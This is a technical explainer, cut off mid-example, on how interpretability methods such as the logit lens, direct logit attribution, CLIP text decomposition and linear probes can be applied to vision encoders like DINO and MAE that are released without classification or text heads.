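# Interpreting vision encoders that have no classification or text head

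## Vision encoders and the outputs they are released with

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors (lists of usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers), which other programs use to classify the image, outline the objects in it or find similar images. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the network computes between the pixels and those vectors. Many of their standard tools come from work on language models, where the last layer turns a vector into a score for every word in a vocabulary. Researchers can pass an intermediate vector through that same layer and see which words score highest. Some vision encoders have a comparable layer, but the popular DINO and MAE families normally run without one, so researchers need a substitute for it to use the same tools.

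### Inside a vision transformer

Nearly all the encoders discussed here are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into non-overlapping squares called patches, flattens the pixels of each patch and multiplies them by a learned matrix. This produces one vector per patch, called a patch token, and the network adds a vector to it that marks the patch's position. Most ViTs also put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It starts with no information about the image and gathers it from the patches as it passes through the network. According to Meta AI, DINOv3 cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 16-pixel patches, which yields 196 patch tokens, one class token and four "register" tokens (extra tokens that don't correspond to any patch), for a total of 201 vectors.

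These tokens pass through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in the common "base" size and 24 in the "large" one. A block has two parts. In the attention layer each token takes in information from the others. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

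Layer normalisation (LN) rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Each block adds its outputs to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A token's vector after the last block is therefore its starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers. The encoder's last step is another layer normalisation.

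A head is whatever comes next: a layer or small network that turns the encoder's vectors into the output some task requires. In the supervised ViT that Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, walks through, the head takes the class token and returns 1,000 scores, one for each category of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Such a score is a logit, and for category *k* the head computes it as

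$$\mathrm{logit}_k = w_k \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_{\mathrm{class}}) + b_k$$

where *b* is a constant. The row of weights *w* is a direction in the encoder's space with a category name attached to it. For a base-size encoder, whose vectors have 768 entries, the whole head comes to about 768,000 weights, against some 86 million in the encoder. It is a tiny part of the network, and the only part with English words on it.

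### What training asks of the last layer

In supervised classification, a head on the encoder outputs one score for each category in a fixed list. People have labelled the training images, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the loss penalises a low probability on the correct label. Training adjusts the head and encoder together, so the encoder learns to produce final vectors that suit that particular head's weights. The original ViT and DeiT (a popular recipe for training ViTs on ImageNet alone) were trained this way. Users keep the head if they want class scores, or replace it with their own if they want general-purpose features.

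CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from images paired with captions. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) describes the method: an image encoder and a text encoder are trained together to place their vectors in a shared space, and the loss pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the others in the batch. The output is a match score, the cosine similarity of two vectors (their dot product once both have length one). Google's SigLIP family uses the same approach but makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-caption pair, where CLIP chooses among all the captions. Neither has a fixed list of categories, so to classify images, a user types in the class names, and the text encoder turns each one into a vector that serves as a row of a classifier's weights. Developers who need only image features often discard the text encoder, along with the small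 projection that maps image vectors into the shared space.

No names enter DINO's training at any point. Caron (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, interprets the method as self-distillation with no labels, distillation being the training of one network to imitate another. A student and a teacher share one architecture, the teacher's weights being a running average of the student's, and the two networks receive different crops of the same image. On each side the class token goes through a projection head. According to Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, this head consists of a three-layer MLP, a rescaling to unit length and a final linear layer. Out comes a long list of scores, which a softmax turns into a distribution, and the student has to match the teacher's:

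$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DINO}} = -\sum_k p_{t,k} \log p_{s,k}$$

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) call these numbers "prototype scores" in *DINOv2*. Nobody chose what any prototype stands for, and the class token does not correspond to a class. DINOv2 adds a second head for the patch tokens, which trains the student to match the teacher's scores for patches hidden from the student. The training objective rewards the network for producing similar outputs for different crops of an image, and Scardecchia explains that this can remove information from the vectors nearest the loss. Users therefore discard the heads after training and take features from just before them, to try to keep that information.

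The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by predicting missing parts of an image. Training hides a large share of the patches (75% in the MMPretrain documentation's example), and the encoder processes only the rest. A second, smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the encoder's vectors along with placeholders for the hidden patches and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. After training, users discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole images. I-JEPA, a related model from Meta, predicts vectors that represent the hidden image blocks instead of their pixels. Meta AI's stated reason is that this can leave out unnecessary pixel-level detail. The predictor is a narrow ViT, 384 numbers wide and 6 to 16 transformer blocks deep, depending on the encoder (Assran, 2023). I-JEPA is also trained without a class token, so a classifier has to start from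 the patch tokens.

### Which output layers the developers publish

Every model in the table was trained with an output head, and most have one available to download, even though people sometimes describe self-supervised encoders as having "no output" or "no head".

| Encoder | Output during training | Is that output layer public? | Classifier or text head released by the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
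| Supervised ViT, DeiT | Scores for named classes | Yes | Not needed: the training output is a classifier |
| CLIP, SigLIP 2 | Match score between image and caption | Yes, with the text encoder | Not needed: the text encoder does the job |
| DINO | Unnamed scores from the class token | Yes, for student and teacher | ImageNet classifiers; no text head |
| DINOv2 | Unnamed scores from the class token and, through a separate head, from patch tokens | No | ImageNet classifiers for all sizes; text head for ViT-L/14 |
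| DINOv3 | As DINOv2 | No | ImageNet classifier for the largest model; text head for ViT-L/16 |
| MAE | Pixels of the hidden patches | In a demonstration checkpoint; the standard downloads hold the encoder alone | Classifiers made by fine-tuning the whole network; no text head |
| I-JEPA | Vectors for the hidden blocks | Yes, in the full checkpoints | None in the original release |

The original DINO release, Facebook Research's *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with DINO*, offers each model either as a bare backbone (the encoder without its head) or as a full checkpoint with the student and teacher projection heads. It also includes ImageNet classifiers for all nine models on its list. In the DINOv2 model list that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues keep with their code, by contrast, every download is "backbone only". Classifiers were available from early on, since a pre-release package by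 Oquab and colleagues already included them, but the text head was not released until June 2025, about two years after the paper. Meta AI similarly described the DINOv3 release as a suite of backbones with a subset of the heads it had used for evaluation.

Nobody outside Meta can easily replace the missing DINOv2 heads. The training code is public, and according to the instructions, training the large model on ImageNet-22k takes about 3.3 days on 96 GPUs. But this produces a new encoder with its own heads, and those heads will not fit the encoder that Meta released. The new encoder is also weaker, since a linear classifier on it should reach about 84.5% on ImageNet, against 86.3% for the released ViT-L/14. Other developers have released more. For RAD-DINO, Microsoft's DINOv2-type encoder for chest X-rays, the contributor fepegar uploaded the DINO head weights in *Add files helpful for fine-tuning*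 so that users could continue the training.

### Why a readout needs names

Most of these encoders lack an output with named components. A person cannot interpret a vector of 768 numbers by looking at it. Interpreting it requires a set of labelled directions in the same space. The dot product of the vector with a labelled direction then gives a score that someone can check against the picture, such as a high score for *goldfinch*. DINO's projection head has many directions, but they are unlabelled. MAE's decoder predicts pixel colours, which people can view as an image, but its output includes no labels for what is in the scene.

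Language models come with a vocabulary of some 50,000 entries, each with its own row in a matrix. Joseph argues that vision has no canonical equivalent, since a yellow patch on a goldfinch could count as "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and the image doesn't determine which. ImageNet's 1,000 categories serve as a makeshift and fairly crude dictionary. When Joseph passed single patches through a supervised ViT's classification head, it labeled the patches on a group of children "abaya", a kind of robe. Joseph attributes this partly to the small vocabulary. ImageNet has no category for children, so the head could not have labeled them correctly.

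A readout is any fixed map from an encoder's internal vectors to quantities that a person can name. A native readout is trained together with the encoder, like the class layer of a supervised ViT or CLIP's text encoder. An added readout is fitted later to a frozen encoder. The DINOv2 classifiers and text head are added readouts, even though the encoder's developers made them, because training them did not change the encoder's weights. One model can have both kinds. For example, a linear ImageNet classifier fitted to frozen CLIP features is an added readout, while CLIP's text encoder is a native one.

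Fine-tuning does not count as adding a readout. The MAE classifiers in the table were made by training the whole network further on labelled images, which changed the encoder's weights. The class layer is therefore native to the fine-tuned network, which is no longer the MAE encoder. Oquab and colleagues observe that MAE features require supervised fine-tuning, whereas DINOv2's work well as they are. The published accuracies fit that observation. A base-size MAE reaches 83.6% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, while a base-size DINOv2 reaches 84.5% with its weights frozen and a linear classifier on top. These figures do not rank the methods, because the two models learned from different data.

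Added readouts also differ in which vectors they take as input. According to the model card *Vision Transformer (large-sized model) trained using DINOv2*, the usual practice is to place a linear layer on the class token, but not all of Meta's published classifiers do this. For DINO's base models, the classifier takes the last block's class token together with the average of the patch tokens. DINOv2's classifiers come in two versions, one using only the last layer and the other using the last four. The four-layer version does not work like the last layer of a supervised ViT, because part of its input is taken from before the end of the residual stream.

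Third parties have also trained heads that are more complex than a single linear layer. *Efficient Probing heads* is a collection of ImageNet heads for 37 frozen encoders. Each head pools the tokens with a learned attention layer, normalises the result and applies a linear classifier. Its makers trained every head for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and at first kept the weights from the last epoch. For 12 encoders whose accuracy had peaked early, they later repeated the training and kept the weights from the best epoch, which changed the readouts but left the encoders as they were.

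## How the logit lens, logit attribution and text decomposition use a readout

The logit lens, direct logit attribution and text-based decomposition all depend on the residual stream being a sum. The head applies its class weights to the full sum, but researchers can also apply them to a partial sum or a single term.

An encoder whose vectors have only two entries is enough to show the arithmetic. Its residual stream starts at zero, and it has no normalisation. One component adds $c_1 = (2,0)$ and a later one adds $c_2 = (0,1)$, so the final vector is $z = (2,1)$. The head has a single class with weights $w = (1,1)$, which gives a logit of

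$$w \cdot z = 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 3$$

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the head to the vector of an earlier layer. If $h_\ell$ is the class token's vector after block $\ell$, and the matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, then

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) + b$$

At the last block, the logit lens gives the model's actual output. In the two-component encoder, the lens gives 2 after the first component, where the vector is (2,0), and 3 after the second.

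The writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, for the language model GPT-2. The vocabulary matrix of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, gave sensible predictions when applied to the middle layers, and these converged on the model's final prediction. When a sentence about GPT-3 broke off at "an aut", the top prediction at one layer was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive".

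*What do your logits know?* (2026) defines the logit lens value at a layer as the model's output if nothing more were added to the residual stream. In the real network, later blocks add to the stream before it reaches the head. A low lens score for the right class therefore doesn't show that the information is missing at that layer. The information may lie along a direction that doesn't affect the head's output until a later block converts it.

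The method also assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this might hold, though neither guarantees it. Each block computes $x + f(x)$, so it leaves the vector unchanged unless it adds something, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones. *interpreting GPT* describes a network that does the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the vectors at each layer. The lens would return nonsense for this network, even though no information would be lost. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the model's behaviour if every matrix connected to it rotates too. In that case the lens values also stay the same, because the head's weights rotate with everything else.

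When coordinates change between layers, researchers translate the earlier layer's vector into the final layer's coordinates before applying the readout. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer, while the Jacobian lens uses the average derivative of the final vector with respect to the earlier one, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains.

### Class scores for every layer and patch

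Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, brought the method to supervised ViTs. They multiplied every token's vector at every block by the classifier's weight matrix and ranked the resulting class scores. Their measure is class identifiability:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

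Ranks start at zero, so a token scores 1 when the correct class ranks highest. The experiments used seven ViT variants and five images from each class of ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with the objects outlined.

A standard ViT's head receives only the class token during training, so it was uncertain whether the head would work on patch tokens. In the last block, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and 72.6% in ViT-L/16, compared with about 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. Surprisingly, the lowest rate (52.1%) came from a variant whose head was trained on the average of the patch tokens.

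When Vilas and her co-authors set the attention between patches to zero in ViT-B/32, the share of patches whose top class was correct fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, roughly chance. Cutting the patches off from the class token made no difference, so patches acquire the class direction from one another. The top class was correct for 71.9% of patches on the object and 56.2% of background patches. When the researchers deleted the object's patches from the input, it was still correct for 38.7% of background patches. A high "zebra" score on a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch shows a zebra.

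The same readout can be applied to weights as well as activations. Vilas and colleagues multiplied the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers by the class matrix. In deeper blocks, they found individual weight vectors that pointed towards particular classes much more closely than those in a network with random weights. The matches were strongest in the MLP layers.

The researchers also compared their method with linear probes, classifiers that they trained separately for each layer and token position of ViT-B/32 on ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes recovered the class more accurately than the model's own head did. But when the researchers deleted patches in order of their scores, the scores from the model's own head significantly predicted which patches mattered to its decision, while the probe scores did not. This is a reason to use a model's own head where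 one exists. The researchers studied only classifiers and left models with other kinds of output to future work.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a supervised ViT-B/16 on 10,000 blurred or noisy images. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new, strongly blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. They then applied the classifier to only the class token after each block. All the models began with about the same probability on the correct class, but in the middle-to-late layers that probability was higher in the models trained on the strongest corruption. The correct class also became the top prediction at an earlier layer than in the original model, more clearly for blur than for noise. This layer comparison includes only images for which the correct class was the top prediction at some layer.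 If fine-tuning changed the head as well as the encoder, the readout could account for part of the difference.

Joseph built a patch-level version into Prisma, an open-source toolkit for vision models. It feeds every patch to the 1,000-class head as if the patch were the class token, and shows the winning category as an emoji. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, it labelled the cat's patches as cat and the toilet's as toilet, so the result looked like a segmentation map, although the model wasn't trained to produce one. The predictions changed across layers, from dog at the input of block 9 to cat at the input of block 10. Some predictions were wrong, such as bagel for the middle of a green apple.

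Not all ViTs produce such maps. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) used the head's score for the correct class to measure the share of images in which patches on the object scored higher on average than background patches. It calls a model "aligned" if that share is at least two thirds and "inverted" if it is below one third. Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, including most standard supervised ViTs at around 98%. Four were inverted, including DeiT-S at 1.4%, even though it classifies images well. For DINOv2 with an added classifier, the share was 94.4% for the base model, 63.5% for the large model, and 41.1% for the large model with register tokens.

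For CLIP-type models, Schaffer and colleagues passed each patch through the projection into the shared space and compared it with the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. In every such model, the background tended to match the object's name better than the object did. OpenAI's CLIP models scored between 2.0% and 4.3%, which means this happened in nearly every image.

They also proved that training need not prevent this. In a one-layer toy transformer, they scaled the attention layer's value matrix by α and adjusted the other weights to compensate. The class token's logits are the same, and optimal, for every positive α and every α of −1 or less, but on average the object's patches score above the background when α is positive and below it when α is −1 or less. The loss depends only on the class token's logits, so it cannot favour one arrangement over the other. The toy model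 doesn't explain why a particular real model ends up aligned or inverted, but it means that anyone relying on patch maps has to check them for each model, even one with a native head.

### Direct logit attribution

The lens applies the class weights to a running total. Direct logit attribution applies them to each term separately. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector $c_0$ and everything the components added:

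$$z = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Without normalisation, the logit splits in the same way, because $w \cdot z = \sum_i w \cdot c_i$. In the two-component encoder, the attributions are 2 for the first component and 1 for the second, which add up to the logit of 3.

The terms can be smaller than whole layers. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention layer's output is the sum of its attention heads' outputs. (These heads are parts of the encoder, unrelated to the head that produces class scores.) Each attention head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it draws on. A class logit therefore splits into contributions from each layer, attention head and image patch. In one of Joseph's examples, the attributions began to separate tabby cat and collie from banana at the eighth layer.

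Real encoders normalise the final vector before the head, and this is where the derivation needs an approximation. Subtracting the mean μ and multiplying by the learned scale γ cause no trouble, because both work term by term, and the learned shift β only adds a constant. The difficulty is the division by the standard deviation σ, which depends on all the terms together. The usual solution is to record σ when the model processes the image and treat it as a constant:

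$$\mathrm{logit}_k = \sum_i \frac{(w_k \odot \gamma) \cdot (c_i - \mu_i)}{\sigma} + \text{constant}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of the entries of $c_i$, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The amounts still add up exactly to the logit, but they no longer equal the change in the logit from removing a component, because removing it would also change σ.

Suppose the toy encoder scales the final vector to length one before the head. The logit becomes 3/√5, or about 1.34, and the attributions become 0.89 and 0.45, still in the ratio of two to one. Removing the first component leaves (0,1), which already has length one, so the logit falls by 0.34 to 1. Removing the second leaves (2,0), which is scaled to (1,0), and the logit again falls to 1. The first component's attribution is therefore twice the second's, although removing either one has the same effect on the logit. Making the first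 component slightly longer would lower the logit, because it would turn the final vector further away from the class direction (1,1).

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this gap for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, renormalised the result, and compared the change in the correct word's logit with the attribution. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. After they fine-tuned the model to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero, so normalisation accounts for the whole discrepancy. The error for a ViT could be quite different.

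A video classifier has the same problem. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) studied VideoMamba, a non-transformer model with a residual stream and a linear classifier after a normalisation. Its logit depends on the direction of the final vector and not on its length, so a contribution that only lengthens the vector should get no credit. Multiplying that contribution by the classifier's weights still gives it some. The part of the readout direction that causes this error made up 32–44% of that direction. *READ* instead averages the logit's sensitivity over the path along which each block moves the vector, which still requires the classifier's weights.

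Even an exact attribution leaves out everything a component does through later layers. An early attention head may supply the information that a later one turns into "goldfinch", but the attribution goes to the later one. Attribution can also overstate a component's effect when a later component cancels it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) examined a small language model in which some components remove what earlier layers had added along certain directions. If a third component in the toy encoder added (−2,0), the attributions would include +2 and −2, which cancel in the final vector.

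### Text-based decomposition in CLIP

CLIP's text encoder can turn any sentence into a direction. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to describe the parts of the image encoder in words. CLIP's image vector is the final class token multiplied by $P$, the projection into the shared space. Since the class token is a sum, its projection is one too. The part that attention head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes from image location $i$ is

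$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

where α is the attention weight from the class token to that location, $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token's vector, and $W_{VO}$ is the head's own matrix. The final normalisation gets the treatment described above: Gandelsman and his co-authors record its scale for each image, fold it into $P$, and spread the constant part equally over the terms. Adding up the terms over all locations gives one vector per attention head, and adding them up over heads and layers gives one per location.

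These vectors all lie in the shared space, so the dot product of any one of them with a sentence's vector measures how much it contributes to the image's match with that sentence. This is direct logit attribution with a sentence's vector in place of a class's weights. If the text vector for "a photo of a dog" were (1,1) in the toy encoder, the contributions to that match would again be 2 and 1, before CLIP divides by the vectors' lengths.

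To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced a component's contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images, which removes whatever is specific to one image, and measured how much worse CLIP became at classifying by class name. Doing this to all the MLP layers at once lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the early attention layers also had little effect, but replacing the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically. These results cover only direct contributions, so the MLPs and early layers may still be essential to the input that the late attention layers receive.

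ViT-L has 64 attention heads in its last four layers. To describe each one, the researchers wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for a small set of sentences whose directions capture most of the variation in a head's output:

1. Run the encoder on many images and store the head's output for each image as a row of a matrix $C$.
2. Encode a large pool of candidate sentences as the rows of a matrix $R$, and keep only the part of each that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
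3. Take the dot product of every sentence with every head output, and choose the sentence whose values vary most across images.
4. Subtract from all the head outputs, and from all the sentences, whatever lies along the chosen direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough sentences.

Because of the subtraction, each new sentence accounts for variation that the earlier ones missed. The procedure is greedy, so it may not find the best set of sentences. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) identifies it as a close relative of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an established signal-processing algorithm.

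ChatGPT wrote the pool of 3,498 sentences, including more of certain kinds, such as colours, that the researchers requested after seeing the first results. To test whether the sentences described the heads adequately, the researchers replaced each late head's output with its projection onto that head's 60 sentences, and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, close to the original 75.25%. Common English words and random vectors did worse than ChatGPT's sentences at every set size tested.

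Some heads received uniform descriptions. The top sentences for one head in layer 22 described photographs of the letters V, F, D, T and X. Other heads had lists of colours, shapes, numbers of objects or places. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Basile and colleagues later reported letter heads in CLIP's late layers too. But many lists have no obvious theme. The list for one head in layer 20 included wood carving, Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. TextSpan always returns its best match from the pool, so an incoherent list could mean that the head has no single role or that the pool lacks the right sentence. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) gives another reason: CLIP learns many more concepts than it has attention heads, so each head has to encode several.

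Naming a head "geolocation" after reading its list of descriptions is a human judgement, and the Waterbirds dataset can be used to test whether such names are useful. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CLIP tends to misclassify water birds shown on land. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the contributions of all the heads they had labelled as location heads. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so about 15 points of the gain depend on choosing heads by their descriptions. The advantage over random removal was smaller in the two other models, at roughly five and six points. These results are better evidence than the lists themselves because they show that the labels can be used to predict the effect of changing the model.

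Grouping the terms by location produces a heat map for any sentence. On 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects, thresholding the map for the class name labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, against 70.3% for the best of six earlier explanation methods. This result is compatible with the inverted patch maps that Schaffer and colleagues found in CLIP, because the two kinds of map compare different vectors with the text. The decomposition uses what the attention heads carry from a location into the class token, while the patch-level lens uses the vector that remains at the location, which the training loss never compares with text.

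*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applies the decomposition to all 384 attention heads of a ViT-L/14 to look for sources of demographic bias. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes a method that matches the heads' weights with a pool of concepts, so it needs no images. Other researchers have automated the decomposition for encoders beyond CLIP, but these encoders first need a map into a space that has text.

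### What remains without class weights or a text encoder

Like supervised ViTs and CLIP, DINO and MAE encoders have residual streams, attention heads and a final normalisation, so much of the algebra above applies to them unchanged.

| Quantity | Needs a readout? | What an encoder alone provides |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at layer ℓ | No | How close it is to the final vector |
| Sum of contributions, $z = \sum_i c_i$ | No | The size and direction of each contribution |
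| Contributions by attention head and location | No | Where in the image each one comes from |
| Attribution, $w \cdot c_i$ | Yes | Nothing, because there is no $w$ |
| TextSpan's directions | For the names only | Directions of greatest variation, without descriptions |
| Class identifiability, accuracy | Yes | Nothing, because there is no correct answer to compare with |

Without a readout, only lengths, angles and variances remain. Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change them. In the toy encoder without its head, one contribution would still have length 2, the other would have length 1, and they would be at right angles. The logit of 3 and its division into 2 and 1 would be undefined, because they depend on the choice of $w$.

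Some useful analyses need only image vectors, not text. Gandelsman et al. searched for similar images by taking the dot product of a single attention head's outputs on two pictures, and the colour head retrieved images with matching colours. They needed text only to learn which head to use. With DINO, someone could run the same search for every head, but would have to name each head by looking at the results. Similarly, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, can replace TextSpan's search. It has an exact solution, but the directions it returns have no descriptions.

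Ablation is harder to transfer to an encoder without a readout. Replacing a component's output with its average works in any encoder, but the CLIP experiments measured the damage by classification accuracy. The obvious substitute is the distance the final vector moves. This distance counts all directions equally, so a component that moves the vector far would seem important even if no later use of the features depended on that direction.

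The names need not be object classes. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) attributes the output of a ViT that predicts entries in a codebook of visual tokens. Its direction is the difference between a set of entries that fills in a shape as convex and a set that makes it concave. The score measures a preference for convexity because of how the researchers sorted the entries.

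*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that gives access to the internal activations of more than 75 models, including DINO and the video encoder V-JEPA. It observes that visual representations generally need decoding methods other than next-token logits, such as cosine similarity or image generation. Neither of these automatically provides a standard of correctness. Vilas and her co-authors could tell when a patch's highest-scoring class was correct because ImageNet has labels and the classification head has a row of weights for each one. *interpreting GPT* also used a weaker standard that needs no labels, the rank of the model's own final answer among the scores at each layer. Even this requires a list of possible answers. For a DINO encoder, the nearest equivalent is the similarity between an intermediate vector and the final one, which can show that the vector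 has stopped changing but not whether it represents a cat or a dog.

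## First view: train a classifier or a lens on the frozen encoder

The simplest way to supply the class weights that a DINO or MAE encoder lacks is to train some. A researcher runs the frozen encoder on labelled images and fits a linear classifier that predicts the labels from the final vectors. Such a classifier is a linear probe:

$$\mathrm{logits} = W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L) + b$$

Here $h_L$ is the class token's vector after the last block, and training changes only $W$ and $b$. The probe has the same formula as a supervised ViT's head, so researchers can use all the same tools with it. They can apply its weights to earlier layers, split its logits into contributions, and use its accuracy to measure the damage from an ablation.

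### The case for a linear probe

Training a probe takes little compute because the encoder needs no retraining. For 12 image datasets, Oquab and colleagues computed DINOv2's features once and fitted a logistic regression to the stored vectors. For ImageNet, researchers can use a published classifier instead of training one, as *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) did with DINOv2-giant.

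The researcher also chooses which categories the classifier names. Oquab and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the same frozen encoders to identify species, places and textures, and trained others on patch tokens to label the regions of an image. On Pascal VOC, a standard segmentation dataset, the giant model's predicted regions had an average overlap of 83.0% with the true ones (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). Patch maps from class-token heads can score the background higher than the object because those heads were never trained on patches. A probe trained on patches avoids this problem.

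The main evidence for this approach is that such simple classifiers work well. A linear probe on DINOv2-giant reaches 86.5% on ImageNet, compared with 86.2% for a probe on the largest OpenCLIP model, which learned from captions. Oquab and colleagues observe that DINOv2's features are compatible with linear layers, "meaning the underlying information is readily available". A linear layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the encoder must already have mostly separated the classes.

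They also tested a classifier with no trained weights, which gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the training set. This reached 83.5% for DINOv2-giant, three points below the linear probe. A small DINO model scored 78.6% with this classifier and 79.2% with the linear probe, so images of the same class already lie close together. The huge MAE model scored 49.4% and 76.6%. MAE's vectors contain much of the information about classes, but the probe has to find directions that contribute little to the overall similarity between images. The argument from readily available information is therefore stronger for DINO than for MAE. A low probe accuracy wouldn't show that the information is absent, because the classes may not be linearly separable. Oquab and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose linear classifiers for simplicity and reproducibility.

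MAE probes also differ in construction. According to *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), pre-training includes a dummy token, which later serves as the class token for the probe, though averaging the patch tokens works about as well. Before the linear layer comes a batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean $m$ from each entry of the encoder's output $z$ and divides it by a standard deviation $s$. After training, $m$ and $s$ are the same for every image, so they can become part of the weights:

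$$w_k \cdot \frac{z-m}{s} + b_k = \frac{w_k}{s}\cdot z + \left(b_k - w_k\cdot\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

This step divides each entry by a fixed number, so it causes no difficulty for logit attribution, unlike layer normalisation, whose divisor changes from image to image. But $m$ and $s$ describe the last layer and may not suit vectors from an earlier one.

### Five ways to read the earlier layers

A probe on the last layer leaves open how to read the layers before it. There are five main designs, all of which give class scores for the vector $h_\ell$ after block $\ell$:

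| Design | Scores at layer ℓ | What it requires | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate probes | $W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | Labels, and a new classifier for every layer | Can a linear classifier find the class here? |
| Reused probe | $W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) + b$ | Only the last layer's probe | Does this layer already represent the class in the way the last layer does? |
| Tuned lens | $W\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + a_\ell) + b$ | The last layer's probe and a trained translator | How well does this layer predict the final class probabilities? |
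| Regression translator | $W\,\mathrm{LN}(M_\ell h_\ell) + b$ | Pairs of vectors for the translator, then any head | How much of the final vector is a linear function of this one? |
| Jacobian lens | $W\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell) + b$ | Derivatives for the translator, then any head | Which classes does this vector push towards, on average? |

The last three designs differ in how they obtain the translator, the matrix that carries $h_\ell$ into the coordinates of the final layer. The tuned lens compares two probability distributions over the classes, $p_L$ from the last layer and $q_\ell$ from the lens, and minimises the KL divergence between them (a measure of how far one distribution is from another):

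$$\min_{A_\ell,\,a_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

The regression translator minimises the squared distance to the final vector, while the Jacobian lens takes an average derivative over many inputs:

$$M_\ell = \arg\min_M \sum_{\text{images}} \lVert M h_\ell - h_L\rVert^2, \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Separate probes are the most widely used of the five. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) fitted them to the class token of a supervised ViT at eight points within every block, instead of only at the block's output, as is usual. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) includes DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders of up to 7 billion parameters. At two of the eight points, both inside the MLP, the vectors have four times as many entries as the residual stream, so a separate probe can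 take them as input but a last-layer probe can't.

The reused probe is the ordinary logit lens with an added readout. It uses that readout as Gao and colleagues used the native head of a supervised ViT, so it needs no further training. It also makes the strongest assumption of the five, that the coordinates stay the same from layer to layer.

### Labels that only a separate probe can find

Separate probes can find a label that all the other designs miss. Suppose there is no normalisation and a middle layer's vector is $(s,t)$, where $s$ is 1 for a bird and −1 for a fish, and $t$ is 1 for a photograph taken by day and −1 for one taken at night. All four combinations are equally common. A later block adds $(0,-t)$, so the final vector is $(s,0)$.

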